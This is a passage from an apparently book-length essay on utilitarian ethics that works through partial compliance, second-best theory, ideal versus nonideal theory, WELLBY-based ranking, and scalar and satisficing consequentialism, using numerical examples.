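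MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* notes that even if the argument succeeded, it might show only that people should not always live by act utilitarianism.

Singer replied that there is usually only one way to tell the truth but many ways to lie. If Ben asks which of ten buses goes to the station and might believe the answer, Ada is more likely to help him by naming the right bus. The handout objects that this advantage disappears for questions with only two answers. If Ben asks whether there is a late train, a lie he disbelieves helps him as much as a truth he believes.

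The American philosopher David Lewis gave a more general reply in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972). He argued that Hodgson tacitly assumed his utilitarians could reason only from the facts he had listed about them. People who speak a common language also know how others have used it. If speakers have usually said "the bridge is closed" when the bridge was closed, Ben has some reason to expect the same from Ada. Once she knows he expects it, telling him the truth has the best consequences.

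Adrian Piper, in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, argues that this begs the question. Gibbard and Lewis rely on earlier regularities, but people whose only public principle was utility could not have established them. The objection is a good one if the society has always been utilitarian. A group that adopted utilitarianism tomorrow would already have a language and a record of mostly truthful speech, though it would owe both to people who had told the truth for other reasons.

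Hodgson made a similar argument about punishment, and Regan answers it in detail. Rex is a dictator who is known to be an act utilitarian and punishes only to deter future crimes. Suppose there will be ten opportunities for crime. After the tenth, punishment would deter nobody, so Rex will not punish. Everyone knows this, so punishing the ninth crime cannot make anyone expect punishment for the tenth, and Rex will not punish the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier crime, so Rex will not punish any of them.

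Regan replies that the argument assumes Rex cannot change what people expect of him. If that were true, he would be right not to punish, because punishment would hurt the offender and deter nobody. But if people who saw him punish one crime would expect him to punish the next, he would have a reason to punish. Likewise, if Ben will trust Ada more after she tells him the truth, she has a reason to tell it. Regan claims only that utilitarians could maintain practices like punishment, not that they certainly would.

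### Theories that fail when everyone follows them

Clare falls short of the standard because she loves her child. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit also asked what happens when everyone does what a theory requires. He called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if it is certain that, when everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person are achieved less well than if nobody had.

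Common-sense morality can fail in this way because it gives people special duties to their own children. Suppose Ada and Ben can each give their own child 10 units or the other's child 15, and neither can influence the other's choice.

| | Ben helps his own child | Ben helps Ada's child |
|---|---|---|
| Ada helps her own child | Both children get 10 | Ada's child gets 25, Ben's gets 0 |
| Ada helps Ben's child | Ada's child gets 0, Ben's gets 25 | Both children get 15 |

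Whatever Ben does, Ada's child gets 10 more units if she helps her own child, and the same is true for Ben. But if both put their own child first, each child ends up with 10 instead of 15. If the benefits went to Ada and Ben themselves, the table would show two egoists in a prisoner's dilemma.

Under the universal standard, each of them should help the other's child, because doing so gives a benefit of 15 rather than 10 whatever the other does. Both children then get 15. Parfit argued that a theory like this cannot be directly collectively self-defeating, because it gives everyone the same aim. Regan's result supports this. The best joint outcome is always one in which everyone acts rightly, so it can never be certain that a group will do worse by following the standard. In the button case, both people fail to follow the standard only when exactly one of them pushes, which gives a total of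 0. If both follow it, the total is 6 or 10.

Parfit did not think the table refuted egoism, because egoism is a theory about what is rational for each person, and each egoist does better for herself by being selfish. He thought collective failure was more serious for a moral theory, because morality is meant for everyone to follow together. He therefore proposed that parents facing such a table should do what would be best for all the parents' children, if enough of the others will do the same.

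People who believe in special duties to their children can accept this without becoming utilitarians. Ada cooperates with Ben because her own child then gets 15 instead of 10. If a stranger's child needed help and no arrangement would benefit hers in return, she could still put her own child first.

### When only some people do their share

In the cases so far, everyone has followed the same theory or been willing to. Suppose a hundred equally well-off people can help the victims of a flood, who need 1,000 units of money. If everyone gives 10, the need is met, but only 40 people are willing to give. Should each of those 40 give 25, or only 10?

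Under the universal standard, how much people should give depends on how much the money helps the victims and how much givers lose. Suppose each unit of money, up to 1,000, adds 3 units to the victims' welfare, and a gift of g reduces the giver's welfare by g²/20, so that each further unit given reduces it by more.

| Who gives | Money given | Victims' gain | Givers' loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
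| All 100 give 10 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 40 give 10 | 400 | 1,200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 40 give 25 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,250 | 1,750 |

The 40 should give 25 each. Cooperative utilitarianism gives the same answer, because the 40 are the people willing to cooperate and this is their best plan given that the other 60 give nothing. If Ada is one of the 40 and the other 39 stop at 10, she should give 30, because each further unit would reduce her own welfare by more than 3. If each unit given added only 2 units of welfare, the 40 should stop at 20 each and leave part of the need unmet.

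Liam Murphy, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), defends a limit of 10. He sees helping others as a shared project and holds that nobody has to sacrifice more because others fail to do their part. Ada may give 25, but the extra 15 is part of what the people who gave nothing owed, and it would be unfair to require her to pay it.

Because the 60 gave nothing, somebody must bear a loss. If the 40 raise their gifts from 10 to 25, they lose another 1,050 units of welfare. If they do not, the victims lose 1,800. The victims are no more responsible than Ada for the 60's failure to give, so the unfairness to her is not enough to show that the victims should bear the larger loss. Murphy could reply that his principle is only about what others may demand of Ada, and agree that it would be better if she gave 25.

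Murphy's principle is hardest to accept in emergencies. Suppose two children are drowning in a pond and two adults are standing beside it. One adult walks away. The other rescues one child and could easily rescue the second. If she only has to do her fair share, she may leave the second child to drown. Most people would think that leaving was wrong, though someone who accepts the principle could say that it would show terrible callousness without breaking a duty of beneficence.

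Singer had rejected a similar argument in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*. According to that argument, he need give only £5 to famine relief because there would be enough if everyone in his position gave that much. He answered that this assumes everyone will give, and he knows that most people will not. He also saw that if everyone gave as much as they could at the same time, without knowing what others were giving, they would give more than the victims needed. But people who can see how much others have given can stop when there is enough.

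Partial compliance can also reduce what people should do. If a project needs 60 people and only 40 are willing, the 40 should spend their time on something else. Someone who joins anyway because "everyone ought to" makes the same mistake as Whiff when he pushes his button alone. Rule consequentialists face a related question when they decide how many people they should assume will follow their rules.

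Many people nevertheless feel that they have some reason to join a worthwhile joint effort even when their own contribution will make no difference. Woodard (2019), in *Taking Utilitarianism Seriously*, makes room for this within utilitarianism by recognising two kinds of reasons. One comes from the consequences of the act itself. The other comes from the good that a pattern of acts by several people would do, and is a reason for each of them to play their part.

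Woodard accepts a willingness requirement, which is roughly that a pattern gives someone a reason to play a part only if the others involved are willing to play theirs. Whiff then has such a reason to push only if Poof is willing. If any pattern that people could carry out were enough, Whiff would have some reason to push even if he knew that Poof would not. The requirement also implies that the 40 givers have a reason to carry out the best plan for 40, but not to act as if all 100 were giving.

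This requirement brings Woodard close to Regan, but they differ about joint efforts that already have more people than they need. If 80 people are taking part in a project that needs 60, the best plan for the 80 is for 20 to do something else, and Regan's cooperators would follow that plan. If each of the 80 also has a reason to do their part in the project, that reason favours staying, and anyone who stays because of it gives up 1 unit of welfare for no gain. A universal utilitarian can encourage people to feel such reasons, because groups in which everyone waits for others to act often achieve nothing. But when enough people are clearly taking part, the extra volunteers should do something more useful.

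## Whether the best outcome shows which changes are improvements

Volunteers who leave an overstaffed project for more useful work only have to judge that one use of their time is better than another. They don't need to know what the best possible world would be like. But because the universal standard defines the best act in terms of the best available outcome, it can seem that people must identify that outcome before they can tell whether a change is an improvement.

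A standard can provide a target, a ranking or a measure of closeness. A target names only the best outcome. A ranking shows which of any two outcomes is better, even if both are far from the best. A measure of closeness gives each outcome's distance from the target, for instance by counting the features they share. People can compare the heights of two mountains without a target or a measure of closeness. The judges of a look-alike contest need both, because they rank contestants by how closely they resemble a particular person. Barrett (2026), in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, uses the contest example to ask whether justice works the same way.

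Outcomes can be ranked by total welfare, just as things can be ranked by height. Measuring how far each total falls short of the best one adds nothing to the ranking. If the best total is 100, outcomes worth 60 and 50 fall short by 40 and 50. If it turns out to be 1,000, they fall short by 940 and 950, and the first is still better. Barrett argues that measures of closeness are generally either unnecessary, because they track what matters and people can compare outcomes on that directly, or potentially misleading, because they track something else, such as how similar two societies' institutions are.

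### Sidgwick on perfect societies

Some of Sidgwick's contemporaries, including the English philosopher Herbert Spencer, thought ethics should begin with the rules of an ideally perfect society, just as geometry begins with perfect lines and circles. Sidgwick replied that geometers also measure irregular lines, and that astronomers calculate the imperfect ellipses they observe, though circular orbits would be more convenient. He concluded that moralists should likewise ask what people ought to do in the world as it is.

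Sidgwick allowed that utilitarians might learn something from imagining an ideally happy society, but they would first have to decide which features of the present could change. Plato's ideal republic still prepares for war, whereas a modern utopia would abolish it. Some people imagine an ideal society with free love, and others one in which married couples never stop loving each other. Poverty could disappear because the rich gave away much more or because the poor could earn enough. Almsgiving would expand enormously in the first society and die out in the second, so they offer opposite models to someone deciding whether to give alms today. Sidgwick concluded that anyone who leaves the firm ground of actual society is surrounded by "an illimitable cloudland".

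Even if we knew in detail the rules by which some future society will achieve the greatest happiness, we would still have to ask whether copying them now would do any good, because they would suit people at that stage of history. Spencer's perfect society has no punishment, because nobody in it harms anyone. If a society with burglars abolished punishment, it would become more like Spencer's but would probably be worse than before. Sidgwick thought we might even reach an ideal society more easily "if we begin by moving away from it".

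He also doubted that anyone could write a complete utilitarian code for people as they are now. People already have moral habits, so a code that takes those habits as part of human nature isn't designed from nothing, while one that ignores them is designed for people who don't exist. A rule that falls short of the ideal may be the best that people will obey, and preaching a better one may weaken the old habit without establishing the new one. Habits change over time, but so do people's knowledge, sympathies and circumstances, so a code that suits people today may not suit their descendants.

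Sidgwick therefore advised utilitarians to mostly follow the morality they find around them and encourage others to, but he thought they also had a duty to help improve it, one rule at a time. To judge a proposed change, they should compare the happiness they expect from keeping the present rule with what they expect from *trying* to introduce the new one. Suppose the present rule produces 100 units of welfare and the new one would produce 120 if everyone adopted it, but a failed campaign would weaken the old rule and leave 90. If the campaign has a one in four chance of success, its expected value is 0.25 × 120 + 0.75 × 90 = 97.5, so the utilitarian should leave the rule alone. She should campaign if the chance is better than one in three. Like an actualist, she considers what people would actually do.

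This test could become an excuse for leaving bad rules in place, since most early campaigns against an entrenched practice fail. To apply it properly, a utilitarian has to count the effect of a failed campaign on later ones. If the campaign in the example would also add 3 units to the expected value of the next attempt, it would be worth running even though it would probably fail.

### The second best

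Economists later found a more general reason to doubt that moving closer to an ideal is always an improvement. A market is efficient if it meets certain conditions, for example that sellers face competition and pay for any damage they do to others. In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if a market fails to meet one condition, meeting another may make matters worse, so meeting as many as possible is not always best. This is called the theory of the second best. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, reports that the economist Harry Johnson encouraged them to publish their article.

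Suppose a single factory makes all the paint in a region. The first thousand tins are worth about £14 each to buyers, and the value of a tin falls by £1 with each further thousand. Each tin costs £2 to make and does £6 of damage to a river. If money matters equally to everyone, the region's net gain from Q thousand tins is 6Q − Q²/2, in thousands of pounds. Without competitors, the factory makes the most profit by selling 6,000 tins at £8. Competition would bring the price down to the cost of making a tin plus any tax on it.

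| Policy | Tins sold | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| One seller, no pollution tax | 6,000 | £18,000 |
| Competition, no pollution tax | 12,000 | £0 |
| One seller, tax of £6 a tin | 3,000 | £13,500 |
| Competition and a tax of £6 a tin | 6,000 | £18,000 |

An ideal market would have both competition and the tax. The existing one has neither but does just as well, because the factory's high price happens to limit pollution by the right amount. Introducing only competition or only the tax would make the region worse off.

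The theory implies only that resembling the ideal more closely does not guarantee an improvement, not that partial reforms usually do harm. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* says that policy analysts who rely on the theory are filling "imaginary economic boxes". The phrase alludes to the historian J. H. Clapham, who complained in 1922 that economists could not say which real industries belonged in their theoretical categories. In the paint example, a regulator applying the theory would need to know the damage per tin and what buyers would pay, and she may know neither. But she would need the same figures to show that introducing competition would help, so not knowing them does not justify the simple rule of removing one fault at a time.

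A large improvement can also be hard to see when it requires fixing two faults at once. Suppose a town could close its centre to cars, run frequent buses, or do both. Closing the centre to cars without adding buses would keep people out, and adding buses without the closure would leave them stuck in traffic. The town could instead build a large car park, but this would use up the money for the buses, and the lease would require the town to keep the centre open to cars.

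| Option | Features shared with the best option | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 0 of 2 | 50 |
| Close the centre only | 1 of 2 | 40 |
| Run the buses only | 1 of 2 | 45 |
| Close the centre and run the buses | 2 of 2 | 100 |
| Build the car park | 0 of 2 | 60 |

A council that judged options by how close they were to the best one would prefer either reform alone to doing nothing, and would leave the town worse off. A council that adopted one measure at a time, and only if it raised total welfare, would build the car park and stop at 60. The town would then be on a local peak, where no single further measure would raise welfare although a higher peak exists.

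The town gets stuck because the council considers only one measure at a time, not because of the ranking, which puts 100 above 60. If the council could adopt both reforms in a single vote, going from 50 to 100 would be one improving step. Similarly, neither Whiff nor Poof could improve on 6 by acting alone, but together they could reach 10.

*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theorem from economic policy to the choice of moral principles. A similar problem affects people who try to become more like perfect utilitarians. Suppose Ada counts her own burdens double, but also thinks that others gain twice as much from her promises as they really do. The mistakes cancel out, so she keeps the right promises. If she corrects only her estimate of others' gains, she will break promises she should have kept. Coming closer to the full utilitarian calculation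 in only one respect can therefore make people's judgements worse, although Bentham thought judgements became more exact as they approached it.

### Whether a ranking is enough

The claim that people should start with the ideal has been most influential in political philosophy, where Rawls thought that a theory of the perfectly just society had to come before a systematic account of how to deal with injustice. In *The idea of justice* (2009), Sen objects that identifying such a society is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing between policies. He notes that someone could also build a utilitarian theory around an ideal, a perfect world of blissfully happy people. But he places Bentham and Mill among the thinkers who compared societies that already existed or could feasibly emerge.

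To show that we can compare two options without knowing the ideal one, Sen imagines choosing between a Picasso and a Dalí. Hearing that the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world doesn't help. In a lecture, Sen (2008) adds that nobody has to know about Everest to find out whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Mount McKinley. He also compares the United States of the time, where more than 40 million people lacked medical insurance, with a United States that had solved only this problem. Neither society is perfectly just, but the second is more just. People who campaigned against slavery did not think that abolishing it would make the world perfect.

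Knowing the ideal is not sufficient either, because it does not show how to rank the alternatives. Someone who prefers red wine to white may like both better than a mixture of the two, although the mixture is closer to red wine than white wine is. A society can also depart from the ideal in several ways, and a description of the ideal does not show, for example, how many small restrictions on speech are as bad as one large injustice in the distribution of wealth.

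If an oracle described the best outcome to utilitarians, they would have the same problem, because they still wouldn't know whether the town should build its car park. But if they had identified the best outcome by calculating totals, they could already rank the others by their totals. The best outcome is the one that ranks highest, so nobody needs to find it before ranking two outcomes.

There may be no best outcome. If it were always possible to add one more happy person without making anyone else worse off, there would be a better alternative to every outcome. People could still rank any two outcomes. Sen points out that comparing pairs is sure to identify a best option only if the ranking is complete and consistent and the number of options is finite.

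An incomplete ranking can also be useful. Suppose a city can afford one of three projects and is uncertain how much each would increase total welfare.

| Project | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination programme | 20 | 40 |
| New road | 10 | 30 |
| Stadium | 5 | 15 |

The vaccination programme is better than the stadium on any estimate. The city cannot tell how the road compares with either, but it can still reject the stadium.

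Sen's critics point out that mountains are unusually easy to compare. A review in La Vie des idées observes that everyone agrees on how to measure height, whereas disputes about justice are partly about what to measure. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) accepts part of Sen's claim but argues that it fails for complex comparisons. Sen's own example of three children and a flute illustrates the difficulty. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob has no other toys, and Carla made it. Sen thinks each child has a serious claim to the flute and that there may be no impartial argument that settles who should get it.

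Universal utilitarians would compare the options by asking how much Anne and Bob would each enjoy the flute, and whether people would go on making things if others could take them away. Their difficulty is convincing someone who thinks the flute belongs to Carla whatever the answers are. To settle that dispute, they have to defend the four parts of their theory, but they don't have to describe a perfect world.

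Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, agrees that for practical purposes it would be enough to order the available alternatives as if they lay on a line from less just to more just. He adds that we could then pursue greater expected justice too. That requires knowing how far apart the alternatives are, as well as their order. If a risky plan could turn out better or worse than the status quo, we can't decide whether to try it without knowing how much better and how much worse. Total welfare provides these amounts, if people can measure it.

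*Vindicating Moral Progress?*, an article on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), also treats moral progress as comparative, since the claim is only that things are better than they were. It suggests starting from judgements that nearly everyone shares, such as that slavery is wrong, without first agreeing on a theory like utilitarianism. But in a 2020 survey, 94% of people in Sweden said society should accept homosexuality, compared with 7% in Nigeria. Where people disagree this much, appeals to agreement cannot show which change would be progress. A universal utilitarian would compare what gay people lose through prison and violence with the discomfort of people who disapprove of them. The harm to gay people is far greater, so acceptance is an improvement, but this will not persuade someone who rejects the comparison.

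*The Concept of Moral Progress* (Albersmeier 2022) distinguishes moral progress from improvements in the world that no moral agent brought about. If a disease dies out by itself, total welfare rises even though nobody has become a better person. This is an improvement by the universal standard, but it isn't moral progress in Albersmeier's sense.

### When a distant target matters

John Simmons, an American political philosopher, defended Rawls's approach in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). He accepted that people can tell which of two lower peaks is higher without knowing where the highest one is. But he argued that if they want to reach the highest, they also need to know whether a lower peak lies on the way to it. The town's car park scores higher than the status quo, but building it prevents the town from reaching 100.

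Barrett gives two reasons why separate improvements can fail to combine into a larger one. Some changes are good individually but bad together, while others are good together but making one first prevents the other. For example, some people want both open borders and generous welfare programmes, but fear that opening the borders first would destroy public support for the programmes. People who look only at the next step will overlook both kinds of problem.

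The American philosopher Gerald Gaus examined how much weight to give to this in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). Gaus (2018) explains that he pictures societies on a mountain landscape, where height represents justice and sideways movement represents becoming more like the ideal society. Moving towards the ideal can make a society less just for a while. *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) quotes his term "The Choice" for the resulting dilemma between fairly certain local improvements and the pursuit of a much less certain ideal.

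Gaus thought that people understand social arrangements similar to their own much better than very different ones. According to the Niskanen Center's *political idealism leads us astray*, he therefore found Sen more right than wrong. Barrett adds that the best forecasters can sometimes predict political events five or ten years ahead, but do little better than chance much beyond that. By the time a society reaches the arrangement it once thought ideal, its technology and circumstances may have changed so much that a different one would be better.

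Universal utilitarians can handle The Choice by comparing whole sequences of events, without giving the ideal any special status. Suppose the figures for the town are welfare per year and the council looks twenty years ahead. Building the car park gives 20 × 60 = 1,200. Running the buses now and closing the centre in three years, once people are used to the buses, gives 3 × 45 + 17 × 100 = 1,835. But if voters then rejected the closure, the town would be left with the buses alone, for a total of 20 × 45 = 900.

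If p is the probability that voters accept the closure, the plan has an expected value of

1,835p + 900(1 − p) = 900 + 935p.

This is more than 1,200 if p is above about 0.32. The council should then accept three worse years for a chance at seventeen better ones. If the finished scheme would be worth only 70 a year instead of 100, success would give 3 × 45 + 17 × 70 = 1,325, and p would have to be above about 0.71. Simmons is right that the council should consider where each step leads, but, as Gaus argues, uncertainty about the destination can make the nearer peak the better choice.

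Finding out more can be worth some loss of welfare, as with the test that would tell Jill which drug was the cure. Suppose p is 0.3, which makes the car park slightly better than the plan. A referendum that revealed in advance whether voters would accept the closure would raise the expected value from 1,200 to about 1,390. But the referendum is useful only while the town can still choose either option, so the council should hold it before signing the lease.

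Barrett recommends a similar general strategy for people who care about the long run. They can favour reforms that teach them something or leave options open, such as policies that expire unless a legislature renews them, instead of aiming at one detailed ideal. He acknowledges the risk that people could use knowledge and flexibility for bad ends.

### Climbing in fog

Gaus assumed that people can see nearby ground better than distant peaks. In *Moral mountaineering*, Moorhouse considers the reverse. Investment in clean energy has good direct effects, but it might let politicians put off larger reforms, and more efficient engines sometimes lead people to drive so much more that total energy use rises. This uncertainty about the overall effect is a form of complex cluelessness, which Moorhouse compares to climbing a mountain in fog, when hikers cannot tell whether the ground ahead goes up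 or down. If they can all see a lit peak in the distance, they can agree to walk towards it, even if the route sometimes goes downhill. Similarly, nearly everyone wants a world with abundant clean energy, so people can agree to invest in it without first settling every dispute about side effects.

Moorhouse does not recommend making the world look more like the ideal at every step. Builders work out which parts a finished house needs and in what order to add them, and they put up temporary scaffolding even though it doesn't make the site look more like a house. He also denies that his advice conflicts with utilitarianism, since utilitarians judge acts by all their consequences, not just the immediate ones.

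A shared goal can help people cooperate. Whiff and Poof would both push if they fixed their minds on the 10 units. But agreeing on a goal does not show that a particular step leads to it. If cheap clean energy did delay the reforms that a clean energy system needs, investing in it would be like running the buses without closing the centre. Moorhouse grants that there may be crevasses on the straight path and that the fastest route sometimes turns away from the summit. His advice works best for steps that nearly any route must include, such as learning to make better batteries, and less well for steps that are useful only if others follow, because people then have to judge whether the others will.

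### Ranking by life satisfaction

Governments and charities already rank some options by a rough measure of welfare. Surveys ask people to rate their satisfaction with life on a scale from 0 to 10. A WELLBY, short for wellbeing-adjusted life year, is one point on this scale for one person for one year. The UK Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), which supplements its manual for assessing public spending, values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000.

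Suppose a scheme for lonely pensioners would raise the life satisfaction of 200 people by half a point for two years. That is 200 × 0.5 × 2 = 200 WELLBYs, worth £2.6 million at the central value and between £2 million and £3.2 million over the range. If the scheme cost £2.4 million, it would be worth funding at the central value but not at the lowest one. If officials were choosing between two schemes that cost the same, they could choose the one that produced more WELLBYs without putting a price on a WELLBY.

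Researchers compare charities in this way too. In a chapter of the *World Happiness Report 2025*, the philosopher Michael Plant and his colleagues estimated how much happiness various charities produce per dollar, and found that some produce hundreds of times more than others. With a gap that large, the ranking can be right even if the estimates are badly wrong. Suppose one charity seems 200 times as good as another, but the estimate is five times too high for the first and five times too low for the second. The first is still eight times as good. Small estimated differences are much less reliable.

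Comparing charities is also harder when some save lives and others improve them. Suppose one charity provides therapy that raises 100 people's life satisfaction by one point for two years, a gain of 200 WELLBYs. For the same money, another saves a child who will live for 50 more years with a life satisfaction of 5. Valuing those years requires deciding which point on the scale is neutral, the level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

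| Neutral point | Therapy | Saving the child | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 250 | Saving the child |
| 2 | 200 | 150 | Therapy |
| 5 | 200 | 0 | Therapy |

The neutral point cancels out in comparisons between ways of improving the same people's lives, but it affects comparisons that involve saving lives, and the survey answers alone do not determine where it is. Few people would accept the last row, where saving a child has no value, but this is an objection to putting the neutral point at 5, not to the therapy.

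WELLBYs also cover only part of what the universal standard counts. Animals and small children cannot answer life-satisfaction surveys, and estimates usually leave out effects on later generations. Even among people who can answer, two who both answer 6 may not be equally well off, and the step from 4 to 5 may not be as large as the step from 7 to 8. Someone can also be satisfied with a life that contains little pleasure, which matters if welfare consists of pleasure.

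Officials also compare only the options they are given. If the town's council asked them to assess the car park, the buses and the closure as three separate proposals, they would correctly rank the car park first. They would find the option worth 100 only if someone thought of adopting both reforms together.

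## Theories that drop the duty to do the best

Universal utilitarianism combines a ranking of outcomes with a duty to bring about the best one available, so a council that adopts the second best of three proposals acts wrongly. Most complaints that the theory is too demanding are about the duty. Some consequentialists therefore keep the ranking but drop or replace the duty. Scalar utilitarians drop it, satisficing consequentialists require only an outcome that is good enough, and progressive consequentialists require people to improve the world.

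Suppose Ada receives a £1,000 bonus and has four options. The figures show how much each would add to total welfare, including her own, compared with keeping the money. We leave long-run effects aside for now.

| Option | Welfare added |
|---|---|
| Keep the money | 0 |
| Give it to the town library | 40 |
| Give it to an eye clinic | 90 |
| Give it to the eye clinic and spend her holiday working there | 100 |

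The library and the clinic would require the same sacrifice from Ada. Working at the clinic adds only 10 to total well-being because she badly needs the holiday she would give up. Under the universal standard, only working at the clinic is right.

### Better and worse without right and wrong

Alastair Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, objects that theories which divide acts into right and wrong treat an act that narrowly falls short of being right as no better than one that falls far short. He thinks utilitarians should only rank acts as better or worse and say by how much. On his view, Ada has most moral reason to choose the option worth 100, nearly as much to give to the clinic, and much less to give to the library. There is no further fact about what morality requires of her.

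Norcross's main argument is that a line between right and wrong would have to matter, and that to a utilitarian it cannot. Suppose Smith and Jones each have a duty to give $10,000 to charity. Smith is wavering between $10,000 and $9,000, and Jones between $9,000 and $7,999. You have time to persuade only one of them to give the larger amount. If crossing the line mattered in itself, you should talk to Smith, who would then act rightly, while Jones will act wrongly either way. But persuading Jones would raise one dollar more, and Norcross thinks no utilitarian would put Smith first.

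He adds that any particular line is arbitrary, including the one between the best act and the next best. People make a great deal of winning a race by a fraction of a second, but they also give medals to the first three runners and could just as easily honour all three equally.

Lawlor (2009), in *The Rejection of Scalar Consequentialism*, answers that the comparison of Smith and Jones shows only that consequentialists do not care about permissibility. Kagan (2025), in *Is Norcross Right about Right?*, makes a similar point in more detail. If your only reasons come from the good you can do, then the fact that Smith would be doing his duty gives you no extra reason to persuade him. Smith can still care whether he does his duty, because someone who acts wrongly has made a mistake. Kagan also notes that people who believe in a duty to do the best can rank wrong acts too. They can say that Ada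 acts wrongly if she gives only to the clinic, and much more wrongly if she keeps the money.

Kagan is right that the example does not refute duties, but it gives utilitarians who believe in them a reason to explain what calling an act "wrong" adds to saying how much worse it is. One possible answer is blame, but, as Hooker noted, utilitarians may have to blame even people who did the right act. In Norcross's example, Agnes has always done as much good as she could, but it would be slightly better to punish her as a scapegoat. It would be absurd to conclude that she did something wrong.

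Another candidate is that "right" means "supported by the strongest moral reasons". Norcross objects that people who believe in acts beyond the call of duty would then be confused about what the word means, which is hard to believe. Kagan replies that the duty to do the best can be true without being true by definition, just as water is H₂O although the word "water" does not mean "H₂O".

### Rightness in degrees

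Sinhababu (2018), in *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way*, keeps the word "right" but holds that acts can be more or less right. In his example, Betsy has promised to watch a documentary with her friend Daniel, but she stays at home and plays video games. This is wrong, but burgling Daniel's house while he is out would be worse, and going to the cinema and blowing it up would be far worse. The moral gap between keeping the promise and breaking it is much smaller than the gap between breaking it and mass murder, and people need a word like "righter" to express this, even if it is bad English.

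This argument avoids what Sinhababu sees as a weakness in Norcross's version, its dependence on whom a utilitarian would rather persuade. He also accepts Lawlor's objection to Norcross's reasoning that if goodness comes in degrees, rightness should too. Distances in a long jump competition come in degrees, but winning does not. Sinhababu therefore starts from the ordinary judgement that some wrongs are worse than others, and asks which theories can explain it. A theory on which theft is wrong just because it is theft has difficulty explaining why stealing food from the starving is worse than stealing it from the well fed, since both are equally thefts. A consequentialist can point to the difference in harm.

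Sinhababu explains where "right" begins by comparing it to "tall". A seven-storey building is tall in a small town but not in midtown Manhattan. Similarly, Ada's gift to the clinic is right compared with what most people do with a bonus. If her only choices are making that gift and giving up her holiday as well, we may be inclined to call only the option worth 100 right.

Norcross (2020), in *Morality by degrees*, also accepts that sentences containing "right" can be true relative to a context. Kagan cannot see how Norcross can accept this and also reject moral demands, as the subtitle, *Reasons without Demands*, suggests he does. Kagan adds that in some conversations the relevant comparison will be with the best option, which will make the theory as demanding as the one it was meant to replace.

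### Whether a theory without duties can guide anyone

The obvious objection to scalar utilitarianism is that people want a moral theory to tell them what to do. Norcross puts it as an argument:

1. A theory that does not guide action is no good.
2. A theory that does not tell people what they ought to do does not guide action.
3. Scalar utilitarianism does not tell people what they ought to do.
4. So scalar utilitarianism is no good.

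He rejects the second premise. If Ada knows that cauliflower is better for her than pizza, she has a reason to eat cauliflower, and the bigger the difference, the stronger the reason. She does not need a duty to eat it. Sinhababu thinks that guidance in degrees is often better than a simple instruction. When Aaron asks how to get to the airport, a friend can tell him that the subway is best, a taxi is fine, walking is a bad idea and stealing a car is a terrible one. If she could only approve one option and reject the rest, she would have to reject taking a taxi along with stealing a car.

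Kagan grants that rankings give some guidance, but he thinks they don't show when the reasons for an act are decisive, so that anyone who does otherwise has made an error. Words like "required" mark those cases. Lawlor also accepts that a scalar theory can guide people only to some extent.

Ada learns that working at the clinic is 10 units better than just giving the money, but she also wants the holiday. She has to decide how much a moral reason of that size should count against her own interests. Norcross says a moral theory cannot settle this. Many people turn to a moral theory for that answer, and the universal standard provides it because it has already counted her interests in the total.

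Sepielli, in *Consequentialism and the Evaluation of Action qua Action*, gives scalar utilitarians a reason not to regret giving up the word "ought". A footballer who makes the best play when he ought, all things considered, to do something else gives the standards of football too much authority. Sepielli thinks people make a similar mistake when they follow "ought" in cases where it conflicts with what it would be good to have happen. We can ask whether an act would be good, just as we can ask whether it would be good if an asteroid missed the Earth. A deontologist will answer that acts are not like asteroids. It may be lucky if a flood kills 50 people and saves 100 others from a drought, but that does not show that a person may kill 50 to save 100. Sepielli's argument is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks it matters who does the killing, though it may reassure people who already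 think it doesn't.

### Good enough

Satisficing consequentialists still distinguish right from wrong, but they hold that an act can be right without being the best available. The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in 1955 as a way of making decisions in which people take the first acceptable option, as Hooker's bicycle buyer should have done.

The American philosopher Michael Slote went further in *Common-sense Morality and Consequentialism* (1985) and earlier work. He described the manager of a resort hotel who finds a poor family stranded outside late at night and offers them a free cabin. She chooses the first empty cabin on her list that is in good repair and large enough, without looking for the best one. Slote thought she had acted well and that morality need not require more. On his view, offering a better cabin would have been a kindness beyond her duty, whereas under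 the universal standard no act goes beyond duty.

The line can also depend on how much the agent would have to sacrifice. Norcross discusses a doctor who hears of an epidemic in a distant village. A satisficer can say that the doctor may stay at home because going would risk his life, but that he would have to post a box of tablets if that would save the villagers.

Slote's example is persuasive partly because the family would have to wait while the manager looked for a better cabin. Without that delay, the case for satisficing is much weaker. If "good enough" means at least 40% of the best available, Ada may give her £1,000 to the library, although the same gift to the clinic would do more than twice as much good. Jamieson and Elliot (2009), in *Progressive Consequentialism*, find it implausible that someone could rightly and knowingly choose the lesser of two benefits that require the same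 sacrifice. They also ask why the line should be at one percentage and not slightly higher or lower, since at 41% Ada's gift to the library would be wrong.

Ben Bradley's *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006) raises a worse problem for satisficing, which may permit people to stop good things from happening. Suppose the clinic is about to receive a grant that will add 100 units of welfare. Ada, who opens its post, can deliberately lose the letter, so that the clinic gets a smaller grant worth 40 units instead. She gains nothing by this. If 40 units is good enough, satisficing permits her to lose the letter.

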